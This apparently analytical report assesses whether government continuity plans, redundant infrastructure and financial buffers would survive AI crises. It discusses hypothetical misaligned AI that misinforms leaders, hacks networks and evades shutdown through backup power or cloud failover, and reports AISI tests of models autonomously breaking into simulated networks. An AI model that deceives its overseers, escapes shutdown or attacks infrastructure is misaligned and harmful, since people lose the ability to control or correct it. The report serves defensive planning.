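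False reports travelled quickly. The White House Situation Room received an unclear report of a threat to Air Force One, and staff relaying it to the bunker replaced the aircraft's name with its code name, "Angel". The president heard that "Angel is next". Few outsiders would have known the code name, so his guards began to fear a traitor on board. The Air Force posted a man at the stairs to the cockpit. Fleischer explained that staff normally filter out unverified reports, but that day everything seemed credible.

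Much of this record comes from interviews conducted years later, and the official inquiry looked at the continuity plans only in passing. The attacks were also a fairly easy test of the plans. The last plane crashed less than 80 minutes after the first, nobody in the presidential line of succession died, and the hijackers could not tamper with the telephones. For many months afterwards, each department had to keep some senior staff outside Washington, according to ABC News' *'Shadow Government' Readies for Next 9/11*.

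### Moving the state's data abroad

Estonia runs most of its public services online, and in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks hit its government, banks and newspapers. It is also small enough that an invader could seize all its territory, including any alternate site. So in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to open a "data embassy", a server room in a Luxembourg data centre that holds copies of Estonia's most important databases, including its land, population and pension registers. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. If Russia occupied Estonia, the government could still prove who its citizens were and what they owned.

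Ukraine had no such arrangement when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its rules had kept much state data inside the country until a week before the invasion, when parliament passed a law allowing the data to move to the cloud. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and said in mid-2022 that it had moved 10 million gigabytes for ministries, universities and companies. The move was just in time, since one of Russia's early cruise missiles was aimed at a government data centre, according to Microsoft. Ukraine's experience is the best evidence that copies abroad can keep a state running, though it also depended on luck and on foreign companies volunteering to help.

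Storing government data abroad protects it from missiles much better than from software. A capable AI system could reach a server in Luxembourg as easily as one in Tallinn if both were online. And if an intruder quietly alters land records and each night's backup replaces the last, the copy abroad will be wrong by the next morning. An agency that takes 60 days to notice the tampering needs copies more than 60 days old, stored where nobody can change them.

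### What the plans assume

Plans built for bombs and fires rest on four assumptions, which hold up differently in each AI scenario.

| Assumption | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is visible | Usually true | The harm is visible, but perhaps not its cause | Possibly hidden for months |
| Leaders are lost suddenly | True in the old disasters | They are present but too slow | They are present but misinformed |
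| Staff can recognise a genuine order | True only with extra checks | Less true as forgeries improve | False if the AI system has the codes |
| Surviving staff know what to do | Less true each year | Soon false where AI does the work | False if they depend on the compromised system |

Officials have to notice an emergency before they can activate a continuity plan. In a rapid takeoff, the decisive event might be a successful experiment inside a company, which would not interrupt any agency's work. In the misalignment scenario, an AI system might keep government services running well while it gained access to more of them.

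An order of succession takes effect when a leader is unavailable, but a president who is at work and receiving false reports keeps full legal authority. Letting subordinates take over whenever they think the president has been deceived would make a coup easier. It would be safer to give leaders a second source of information that does not pass through the same computers, such as officers who report by telephone what they see themselves.

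Software can do damage in minutes, so the twelve hours that would be reasonable for opening a new office after a fire may be too long in an AI crisis. Agencies that permanently spread their work across locations avoid that delay, which makes FEMA's preference for this approach even more sensible in a rapid takeoff.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario RAND used to explore how senior officials might react to an AI crisis. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, who acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

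In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and seizing factories, and they do not communicate or reveal any motive.

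The players struggled most with working out who was responsible, because the possible answers required incompatible responses. If China had attacked, they wanted to move forces quickly to deter it from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a runaway AI system had caused the crisis, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military command systems.

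In every run, the players asked for a way to switch off particular machines without shutting down everything else, which would require cooperation from the companies that make and run them. They also wanted faster analysis of unfamiliar AI systems, backups for finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone networks needed for all this. Two groups wanted a plan for addressing the public but could not agree on what to tell people. Some players thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

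Exercises like these are good at finding gaps. Nobody in the scenario had killed a cabinet member or bombed a headquarters, so the committee might not have known what to do even with a perfect order of succession. The requests for cooperation with companies and China also fit the ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, who used a different method and ranked coordination highest under most of their rules.

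The runs cannot show how likely such a crisis is, or whether the requested capabilities would work, since no one used them. RAND decided how far the agents had spread, and many players concluded that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND also gave the committee accurate briefings and identified the culprit after a week, and a real committee could not count on either. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and only one group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

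Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, which would be more informative. Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in a series that had reached 52 runs when Girven described it for RAND. A request that recurred across all nine would be more convincing than one from a single scenario. AI companies have started their own worst-case planning, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, so governments could invite them to joint rehearsals.

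### Forged orders

Officials often trust an instruction because they recognise the voice, the face or the number. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempt failed. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake.

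A continuity plan makes this kind of fraud easier in some ways. During an activation, staff expect strange orders from people they have never met, over channels they rarely use. The plan may also require them to act quickly and skip the usual approvals. The "Angel" report shows how much people can trust a message because it contains one code word, even when the word was included by accident.

Separate authentication means checking an order by a route that the message did not use. Two offices could exchange sealed, printed lists of numbered words in person. When an order arrives, the receiver picks a number at random and asks for the word beside it, and both sides then cross that word out. Someone with a perfect copy of a minister's voice but no list would fail. The lists must never go on a computer, and they don't help if the real minister has been deceived.

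Checks take time, which is a serious problem in a rapid takeoff. As one compromise, staff could take reversible steps, such as disconnecting an office from the internet, on a single confirmed order. Steps they cannot undo, such as a military strike, would require two confirmations by different routes.

### Staff and sites that depend on the same AI

Suppose an agency once had 1,000 clerks who each handled 40 claims a day, and now has 50 clerks and an AI system that does most of the work. If the agency has to switch the system off, the clerks can handle at most 2,000 of the usual 40,000 daily claims, and fewer if some have forgotten how. The agency would face this shortfall even if its order of succession, alternate site and records were all intact.

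Rocky Scopelliti's article *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, published by the continuity managers' body BCI in October 2026, proposes a test for organisations in this position. The test is whether people could notice that an AI agent is misbehaving, cut it off from other systems, withdraw its permissions, carry on without it, and work out afterwards what it did. Scopelliti suggests rehearsing for an AI that is unavailable and for the harder case of one that is working and authorised but wrong. The article gives no results from any organisation that has tried the test, but noticing the problem seems likely to be the weakest point, since staff may learn about the agency's work mainly from the agent's own reports.

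Alternate sites have a similar weakness. The FEMA directive says an agency's backup data software and equipment should be standardised throughout the organisation. This helps after a fire, because staff who move to the new site already know the tools. But it also means that a flaw in the standard software affects both sites at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. A second site then offers almost no protection against an attacker who has found the flaw. Backup power and networks that serve both sites carry the same risk.

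A small, separate system for only the most urgent functions would be more practical than two complete sets of software, which would be expensive and leave staff with a poor knowledge of one of them. A pensions agency, for example, could keep last month's payment list on paper and on a few offline computers from a different supplier. Banks could agree in advance to repeat those payments if the agency cannot produce new ones. Some people would receive the wrong amount, but the agency could correct that later.

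Plans for returning to normal operations also need redesigning. Engineers can inspect a flooded building and declare it safe, but after an AI attack, staff may be unable to tell which computers are safe. They would then need clean machines and trusted copies of the software from before the attack. Restoring systems this way may take far longer than 30 days.

None of these remedies works if staff first read about them during the crisis. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find the blind spots that checklists miss. For AI, a useful exercise would be to switch off an agency's AI tools without warning for one working day, starting with functions where a delay hurts nobody. This would quickly show which written instructions had gone out of date.

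### A government that survives but loses influence

The stated goals of American continuity policy are to preserve constitutional government and keep the most essential functions going under all conditions. A state could meet both goals the whole time humans were gradually losing influence to AI.

In a hypothetical finance ministry, AI forecasts tax revenue, drafts the budget options, estimates their effects and later reports how well they worked. The minister chooses an option, parliament votes on it, and when the minister dies a successor takes over within the hour. All of this is legal, but ministers no longer have any way to discover that the AI left out a better option, and the officials who might have told them retired years ago.

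A continuity inspector would probably rate the ministry highly, because its work no longer stops when staff fall ill or the building floods. The directive tests whether essential functions continue, and the ministry would pass even if people could no longer direct those functions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states look after people partly because they need their labour, the ministry also has less reason to serve the public than it once did, even if it follows the constitution faithfully.

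Governments could also, for example, require each agency to report every year which essential functions its own staff could still run and redirect without AI. If the list steadily shrank, parliament could at least debate the decline. Keeping those staff would cost money every year, even in years without a disaster to justify it, and a government under pressure to save would be tempted to cut them first.

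### Continuity plans in each scenario

| Part of the plan | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession and delegated authority | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Alternate sites | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Essential records, including copies abroad | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
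| Protected communications | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Paper procedures | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps its value |

Fires, wars and epidemics still threaten governments if AI spreads slowly, and existing continuity plans suit those threats. Even in this scenario, protected communications need better authentication, because criminals and hostile states can already imitate officials.

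In a rapid takeoff, leaders would need to delegate some decisions in advance, with clear limits, because events could move faster than a cabinet can meet. Agencies would have to rewrite their paper procedures often, since their work would keep changing. Alternate sites and records remain useful if a hurried reorganisation leads to accidents or attacks, as it might.

In a sudden misalignment crisis, a lawful government that could still give believable orders would be very useful, because someone would have to direct grain stores and power stations. Without a redesign, though, a continuity plan could do harm, because it delegates such broad powers that anyone who forged a single order could command an entire agency. If the misalignment is gradual, the whole plan is irrelevant, because the government never stops working.

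## Does redundant infrastructure protect against capable AI?

Continuity plans depend on electricity and working networks, which engineers protect with redundancy. Suppose a hospital's records system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the hospital buys a second, equally reliable system. If the two fail independently, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

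Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a flood in the building they share. Both are then down for 0.1% of the time because of shared causes, and the other failures, 0.9% for each system, occasionally overlap by chance:

chance that both are down = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

That is about nine and a half hours a year, nearly eleven times as long as before. A third copy would prevent only about 40 minutes of it, because failures with a shared cause (common-mode failures) account for almost all the rest. The hospital would do better to move one system to another building.

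This arithmetic assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker who can exploit a component that both systems share can disable them at once, so the chance of losing both is roughly the chance that the attack succeeds. If the attacker is a capable AI system, that chance could approach certainty, even if each system rarely fails in normal operation.

### Copies, different designs and manual fallback

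An exact copy of a system protects against worn-out parts and local accidents. It is cheap to run because staff learn one system and keep one set of spares, but it has every flaw of the original.

Two systems of different design may have different flaws. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one design, the chance of breaking into both systems in a pair is 10% if they are identical and 1% if their designs are unrelated. If better AI raises the attacker's chance against each design to 90%, the chance of breaking into both unrelated systems rises to 81%, so using different designs gives much less protection against an attacker who can break into almost anything.

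Different designs are also less independent than they look. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. At least two versions failed together in 1,255 of the tests, far more than expected by chance, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Rival suppliers who write their software with the same AI model might share even more mistakes.

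Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee that one will be available. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026 (Slater-Robins, 2026, *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*). A firm that used one of these companies as the backup for another could have lost both.

Manual fallback means people do the job without the failed system, for example by turning a valve by hand. In December 2015, hackers switched off substations at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A network attack cannot turn a handle that has no motor, although an attacker can still deceive the person holding it. The main weakness of manual fallback is that people are slow.

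### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that runs deep inside Windows computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made the program try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. Computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's checking software had missed the error, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

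Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. A spare computer that ran the same security program was no help unless it happened to be switched off at the time.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because someone often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Some machines also needed a recovery key to unlock their disks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Roughly 97% of the affected computers were working again by 25 July.

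An organisation can reduce this risk by updating half its machines and waiting a day before updating the rest. But the second half stays open to attack for that day, and AI helps attackers exploit newly announced flaws sooner. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews), Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, describes this choice between breaking systems with hasty updates and leaving them exposed. She spoke in November 2026, after a run of failures that included a daylong Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to American flights. Officials found no evidence that the series as a whole was coordinated or malicious. As companies speed up their updates, they may cause more failures like CrowdStrike's without any attacker.

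### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The blackout affected about 55 million people, according to Bialek (2026). Grid operators plan for the failure of any single component, and the system had met that standard all morning, according to Digital Substation's summary of the official inquiry.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause for Spain's grid collapse. The power flowing through the grid had begun to swing back and forth, and the operators' measures to calm it also raised the voltage. Generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves when the voltage is too high. But many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and triggered more. Within about 20 seconds Spain lost roughly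 2,000 megawatts in three large steps. This was only 8% of its demand, but by then the collapse could not be stopped.

The backups failed for several reasons. Many generators had protective settings that did not meet the rules or suit the system, so they disconnected when the grid needed them. An automatic scheme cut off customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not reduce excess voltage. Operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment manually. Only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, and they had no time to connect the rest.

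The Iberian grid disconnected automatically and safely from the rest of Europe, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, so the blackout did not spread across the continent.

Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. A nuclear plant generally needs about 10% of its rated output and a modern gas plant 5% to 10%, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Operators therefore begin with a "black start", usually at a hydroelectric station, where a battery or small diesel generator supplies enough power to let water through the turbines. The station then energises a nearby line, and operators connect customers a few at a time so that demand never exceeds supply. Once this small grid, or "island", is stable, it can start other stations. Operators join two islands only after matching the timing of their currents, since a mismatch could damage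 equipment or black out both.

Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. By 15:30 it had eight electrical islands running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Some black starts failed, so it helped that operators had several stations to try. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00. The inquiry recommended that operators test their black-start stations every three years.

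Other companies' backups had mixed results during those hours. According to GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, mobile phone masts without batteries or generators failed at once, and the others kept working only if mains power returned before their reserves ran out. The Portuguese operator MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries, did better than its rivals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025). The Internet Society found from internet traffic records that diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail hours into the blackout. A generator that passes a ten-minute monthly test may still fail when it has to run for several hours.

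### What AI can now do to a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberate way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

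| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using these models for hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. On a monitored network, someone might well notice an intruder who needs 15 hours.

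The results on real products are less extreme. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment using real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September 2026 but have used familiar weaknesses.

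Even so, at $168 an attempt, attacking 1,000 networks would cost $168,000 in model use, less than many security experts earn in a year. Breaking into both a main system and a differently designed backup might cost an attacker only a few hundred dollars. Redundancy has worked against human hackers partly because their time is scarce, and this protection is disappearing.

An updated version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

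### What AI can do for defenders

The same ability to find flaws lets defenders repair them first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. A flaw needs repairing only once, so in principle defenders could eventually fix every serious one in software that rarely changes.

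Programmers can go further with machine-checked software. They state exactly what a program must never do, such as write outside its own memory, then write a mathematical proof that it never does so, and a computer checks every step. Experts took about 20 person-years to build and verify seL4, a small operating system core of under 10,000 lines, and AI can now do much of this kind of work. American military researchers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and let hackers into one part of its computer, but the hackers could not reach the flight controls.

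A proof that software is correct covers only what the people who wrote it thought to state, and it usually assumes that the hardware works. It also doesn't protect against stolen passwords. Over the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), which machine-checked code would not have stopped.

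Defenders also have to install their repairs. The computers that control a power station may be 20 years old, and the owner may have to stop production to update them. An attacker can let an AI system experiment freely because the attacker loses nothing if the target breaks. AI therefore probably favours attackers on old infrastructure for some years, and could favour defenders once they have replaced it. The proofs would be most valuable in small, critical components, such as the switch that connects a main system to its backup.

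### Building resilience in before people lose the skills

In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the spread of AI through essential services to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and his co-authors propose that governments and companies make AI in infrastructure safer now, using methods already established for other risky technologies. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so they can afford to add protection during construction. Adding it later may be impractical or too expensive.

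The paper also warns that AI is becoming essential to running the grid, while data centres depend on the grid's power, as well as on water and telephone lines. If operators needed AI to restart the grid, a blackout could leave them unable to do so because the AI would have no power. The black-start procedure, at least, should therefore work without AI.

Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* recommends that owners map the systems AI relies on and test whether one failure spreads to the rest. This would be a sensible first step, because companies often don't learn that their two suppliers use the same data centre until both fail.

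*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes limits on what AI may do alone in infrastructure. It describes four kinds of human oversight and matches them to sectors by how complex and risky the task is and how severe a failure would be. This is better than requiring a person to approve everything, which would have been too slow in the last 90 seconds before the Iberian blackout. A machine has to act in those seconds, and its owners can restrict it in advance to a few safe actions. People can make the slower decisions, such as which districts get power back first.

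But these people need to know the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators only the hardest work, dealing with failures, while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them for it. AI makes this worse because it can also handle many of the unusual cases.

A water company that needs 30 operators a day to run its pumping stations by hand, but has kept only nine, would have the same problem as the agency with too few clerks for its claims. It should decide beforehand which stations to keep running, giving priority to those that serve hospitals and the most people.

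Price (2026) warns in a RAND commentary, *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, that skills could disappear even before AI is ready to replace them. If employers merely expect permanent automation, they may stop training people, and young people may stop choosing these careers. A reserve of trained workers, similar to an army's part-time soldiers, would guard against this. Reservists would have to work regular shifts on the real equipment, because someone who only earned a certificate five years ago would not know details such as which valve sticks.

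### Backups that keep the wrong system running

Backup generators keep hospitals running through a power cut, but they also keep data centres running, including any that host an unwanted AI system. Suppose a government cuts a region's power to stop such a system. If the data centre has two days of diesel and the hospital has three, the AI stops after two days and the hospital has one day left. If the data centre gets more fuel before the hospital does, the hospital could lose power first. Some large AI data centres also generate their own power from gas, so cutting grid power would hardly affect them.

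Spare computing capacity could also keep an AI system running when people try to shut it down. Cloud companies can automatically move a customer's work to another region when a data centre fails, and a deliberate shutdown could trigger the same transfer as a fire. A hospital's records may also be in the same building as the AI system, so switching off the building could disable both.

Some proposals could make this conflict worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector, including data centres, as critical infrastructure (SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026)). The designation would give AI companies the federal help they need against cyberattacks. But if it also gave data centres priority for fuel and electricity, it would make them harder to shut down. Any such law should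 keep protection against intruders separate from protection against a lawful shutdown.

Engineers could separate essential services from AI computing in several ways.

| Design | Effect on essential services | Can people stop AI without stopping them? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators at every site | They run for days | Only if data centres run out of fuel first | Data centres may have more fuel |
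| Local grids for essential services | They run for as long as local generation lasts | Yes, by cutting the main grid | Some data centres make their own power |
| Separate supply for AI, with switches worked by hand | Their power is unaffected | Yes, if their software runs elsewhere | Copies of the AI may run in other places |
| No backup power for AI work that can wait | They are unaffected | Only while the grid is down | Data centre owners lose money in ordinary power cuts |

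A microgrid is a group of buildings with its own generators that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. When Hurricane Sandy cut power across New Jersey in 2012, Princeton University ran much of its campus this way. A town could put its hospital, water pumps and telephone exchange on one. This would protect them in storms as well, so it is worth paying for even if AI never gets out of control. The controls should work without the internet, since a remote attacker could otherwise switch off the microgrid too.

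Manual shutdown controls are cheaper. Nuclear power stations already have them, to stop the reactor even if the main computers fail. A data centre could have similar switches for its mains supply, generators and external data cables, with staff who practise using them. Switches that are easy to reach also make sabotage and false alarms easier, so owners might require two people from different organisations to operate them together.

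The two designs work best together. Switches can shut down one building with little harm to anyone else, but only if someone knows which building to shut down. Local grids make a much wider power cut survivable, though it would still be very harmful to everyone outside them. Leaving some AI computing without backup power would also help, since a company can pause the training of a model and resume it later. A model that helps run an ambulance service cannot be paused safely, so it should run on separate machines.

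Anyone who orders a widespread power cut must also be able to restore power afterwards. Spain took almost 16 hours to do so after its 2025 blackout, with undamaged equipment, working computers and help from two neighbours. If many countries shut down their grids at the same time, none could import power from another, and operators would have to check their control computers for tampering before trusting them. Local grids with spare capacity could provide some of the first islands, the separately powered areas that operators join together to rebuild the wider grid.

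### Redundancy in each scenario

| Measure | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate generators and power lines | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Duplicate computer systems | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned | Irrelevant |
| Backup systems of different design | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
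| Manual fallback | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps its value |
| Local grids for essential services | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Backup power for AI data centres | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Harmful |

If AI spreads slowly, storms and worn-out parts will still cause failures, and ordinary duplicates handle those well. Computer systems need changes even then, because criminals can already rent AI that finds flaws the duplicates share. Staggering updates and keeping a clean copy offline would remove much of the risk. Owners would also have years to replace old equipment with machine-checked software, provided they keep training operators in the meantime.

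In a rapid takeoff, attack and defence may both improve within months, and an organisation that updates once a quarter would fall far behind. AI would have to install many software fixes itself, which makes another failure like CrowdStrike's more likely. People could no longer run some automated processes at full speed, so manual fallback should aim to provide a minimum service, such as drinkable water at low pressure. Backup power for data centres would also be more valuable, because more of society would depend on AI that still does what its operators want.

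A capable misaligned AI could defeat two identical computer systems almost as easily as one. A backup with a different design would help if it stayed disconnected until people needed it, and generators would need manual controls. Falling back on manual operation is the most dependable measure in this scenario, but it supports far fewer people than the systems it replaces.

Under gradual disempowerment, infrastructure keeps working, so backups don't help. Trained operators might still help a little, because a society whose people can run its water and power systems themselves has a real choice about how much to leave to AI.

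## Do savings, public funds and insurance hold their value?

Money is the most flexible buffer because its owner does not need to know in advance what will run short. But it only works if somebody accepts it, and most financial buffers are designed for trouble that ends within a year or two.

### What each buffer is sized for

| Buffer | Shock it suits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Household savings | A lost job or a large bill | Three to six months, if people follow the usual advice |
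| Unemployment insurance | A recession | Up to 26 weeks in most American states |
| Private insurance | Fires, thefts and accidents that strike few people at once | One policy year at a time |
| Bank capital | Loan losses in a deep recession | About two years of heavy losses |
| Government borrowing room | Wars, recessions and epidemics | Until lenders demand much higher interest |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Falling oil income or an ageing population | Indefinitely, if the state spends only the returns |

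Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, who bear losses before depositors do. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund.

In past crises, governments borrowed to top up the smaller buffers. Only a little over half of American adults told the Federal Reserve in 2024 that they had three months' spending set aside. After the 2008 crash, Congress extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks, and in 2020 it added $600 a week. The federal deficit reached about 15% of GDP that year.

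Governments' room to borrow therefore matters most in a long crisis, and they have been using it up. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* puts this year's deficit at about 6% of GDP in the United States, 5% in France and 4% in Britain. Governments can also lose that room quickly. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and within days the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to stop their price collapsing.

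Losing a job to AI could hurt workers for much longer than 26 weeks. Workers displaced by new technology earned less than other workers over the following decade and had less secure jobs, according to Goldman Sachs research summarised by Whiteboard Advisors.

Private insurance has a different weakness, since an insurer can fail if many customers claim at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to a cyberattack. An insurer that charges each firm $15,000 collects $15 million and expects to pay about $10 million. If one shared flaw lets an AI system into 300 of the firms, the claims come to $300 million and the insurer fails. To limit this risk, the Lloyd's of London market has since 2023 required many cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that cripple a country.

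### The double squeeze on public finance

AI that replaces workers cuts a government's income and raises its spending. Suppose a state collects 40% of GDP in tax, half of it from wages. If total wages fall by 10%, wage taxes drop from 20% of GDP to 18%, so revenue falls by 5%. If benefit spending also rises by 2% of GDP, the state has to find an extra 4% of GDP every year.

If wages fall and GDP is unchanged, profits rise by the same amount, so the income is still there to tax. But a state that taxed wages at 40% would have to collect 40% of the extra profits to replace the lost revenue. Most countries tax profits at a lower rate, and they collect very little from a foreign AI company that books its profits elsewhere. The Government Office for Science expects a large share of the gains to go to the leading AI companies, their investors and the owners of key inputs.

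A fund worth 20% of GDP would fill a gap of 4% for five years if it only kept pace with the economy. If its return beats economic growth by r, and the state withdraws money at the end of each year, it lasts:

years = −ln(1 − r × fund ÷ gap) ÷ ln(1 + r)

| What the fund earns | Years of cover |
|---|---|
| The same as economic growth | 5 |
| 3% a year more than growth | 5.5 |
| 5% more | 5.9 |
| 10% more | 7.3 |
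| 20% more | No limit |
| The same as growth, after a 40% crash at the start | 3 |
| 2%, while the economy grows by 30% a year | 3 |

Ordinary returns make the fund last only months longer, so its size matters more than how well its managers invest. The last row shows the danger of holding cash in a rapid takeoff, though it assumes that the gap grows with the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, a boom would soon make them affordable, provided the state could tax the gains.

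Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth several times the country's annual GDP, so covering a gap of 4% of GDP would take only about 1% of the fund each year. But Norway has spent three decades saving its oil income, and few other countries have a similar fund.

### What the job figures show

The squeeze may have begun, but the evidence is ambiguous. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that this was more because employers had stopped hiring than because they had laid people off. The share of job adverts for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its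 recent average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the whole economy.

The two organisations caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose over the same period, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes that the 2005 to 2019 trend would have continued for another seven years, giving 33.4 million jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million. If underlying annual growth had been two-thirds of a percentage point lower after 2019, for any reason, the gap would disappear.

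RAISE US is not neutral either. It is a new charity with more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment company Apollo, found an effect on pay instead. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how much workers in each one used Anthropic's Claude. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations with the heaviest use, with no detectable loss of jobs. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners. The total loss was $28 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of American wages, far below the 10% in the example above.

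Slow hiring may be harder for a government to notice than layoffs. A graduate who never gets a first job pays no wage tax and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, because eligibility depends on past earnings. Claims could therefore stay low while the tax base shrinks.

Job losses could be much larger. Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that losses could reach that share within four years, which would be more than six million jobs on the Burning Glass count. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather use the revenue from AI to create work in care, education and public services than compensate people for lost jobs (Irwin and Brown). His plan would preserve some of the wage-tax base, but the state would have to pay most of those wages.

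### If the AI boom ends in a bust

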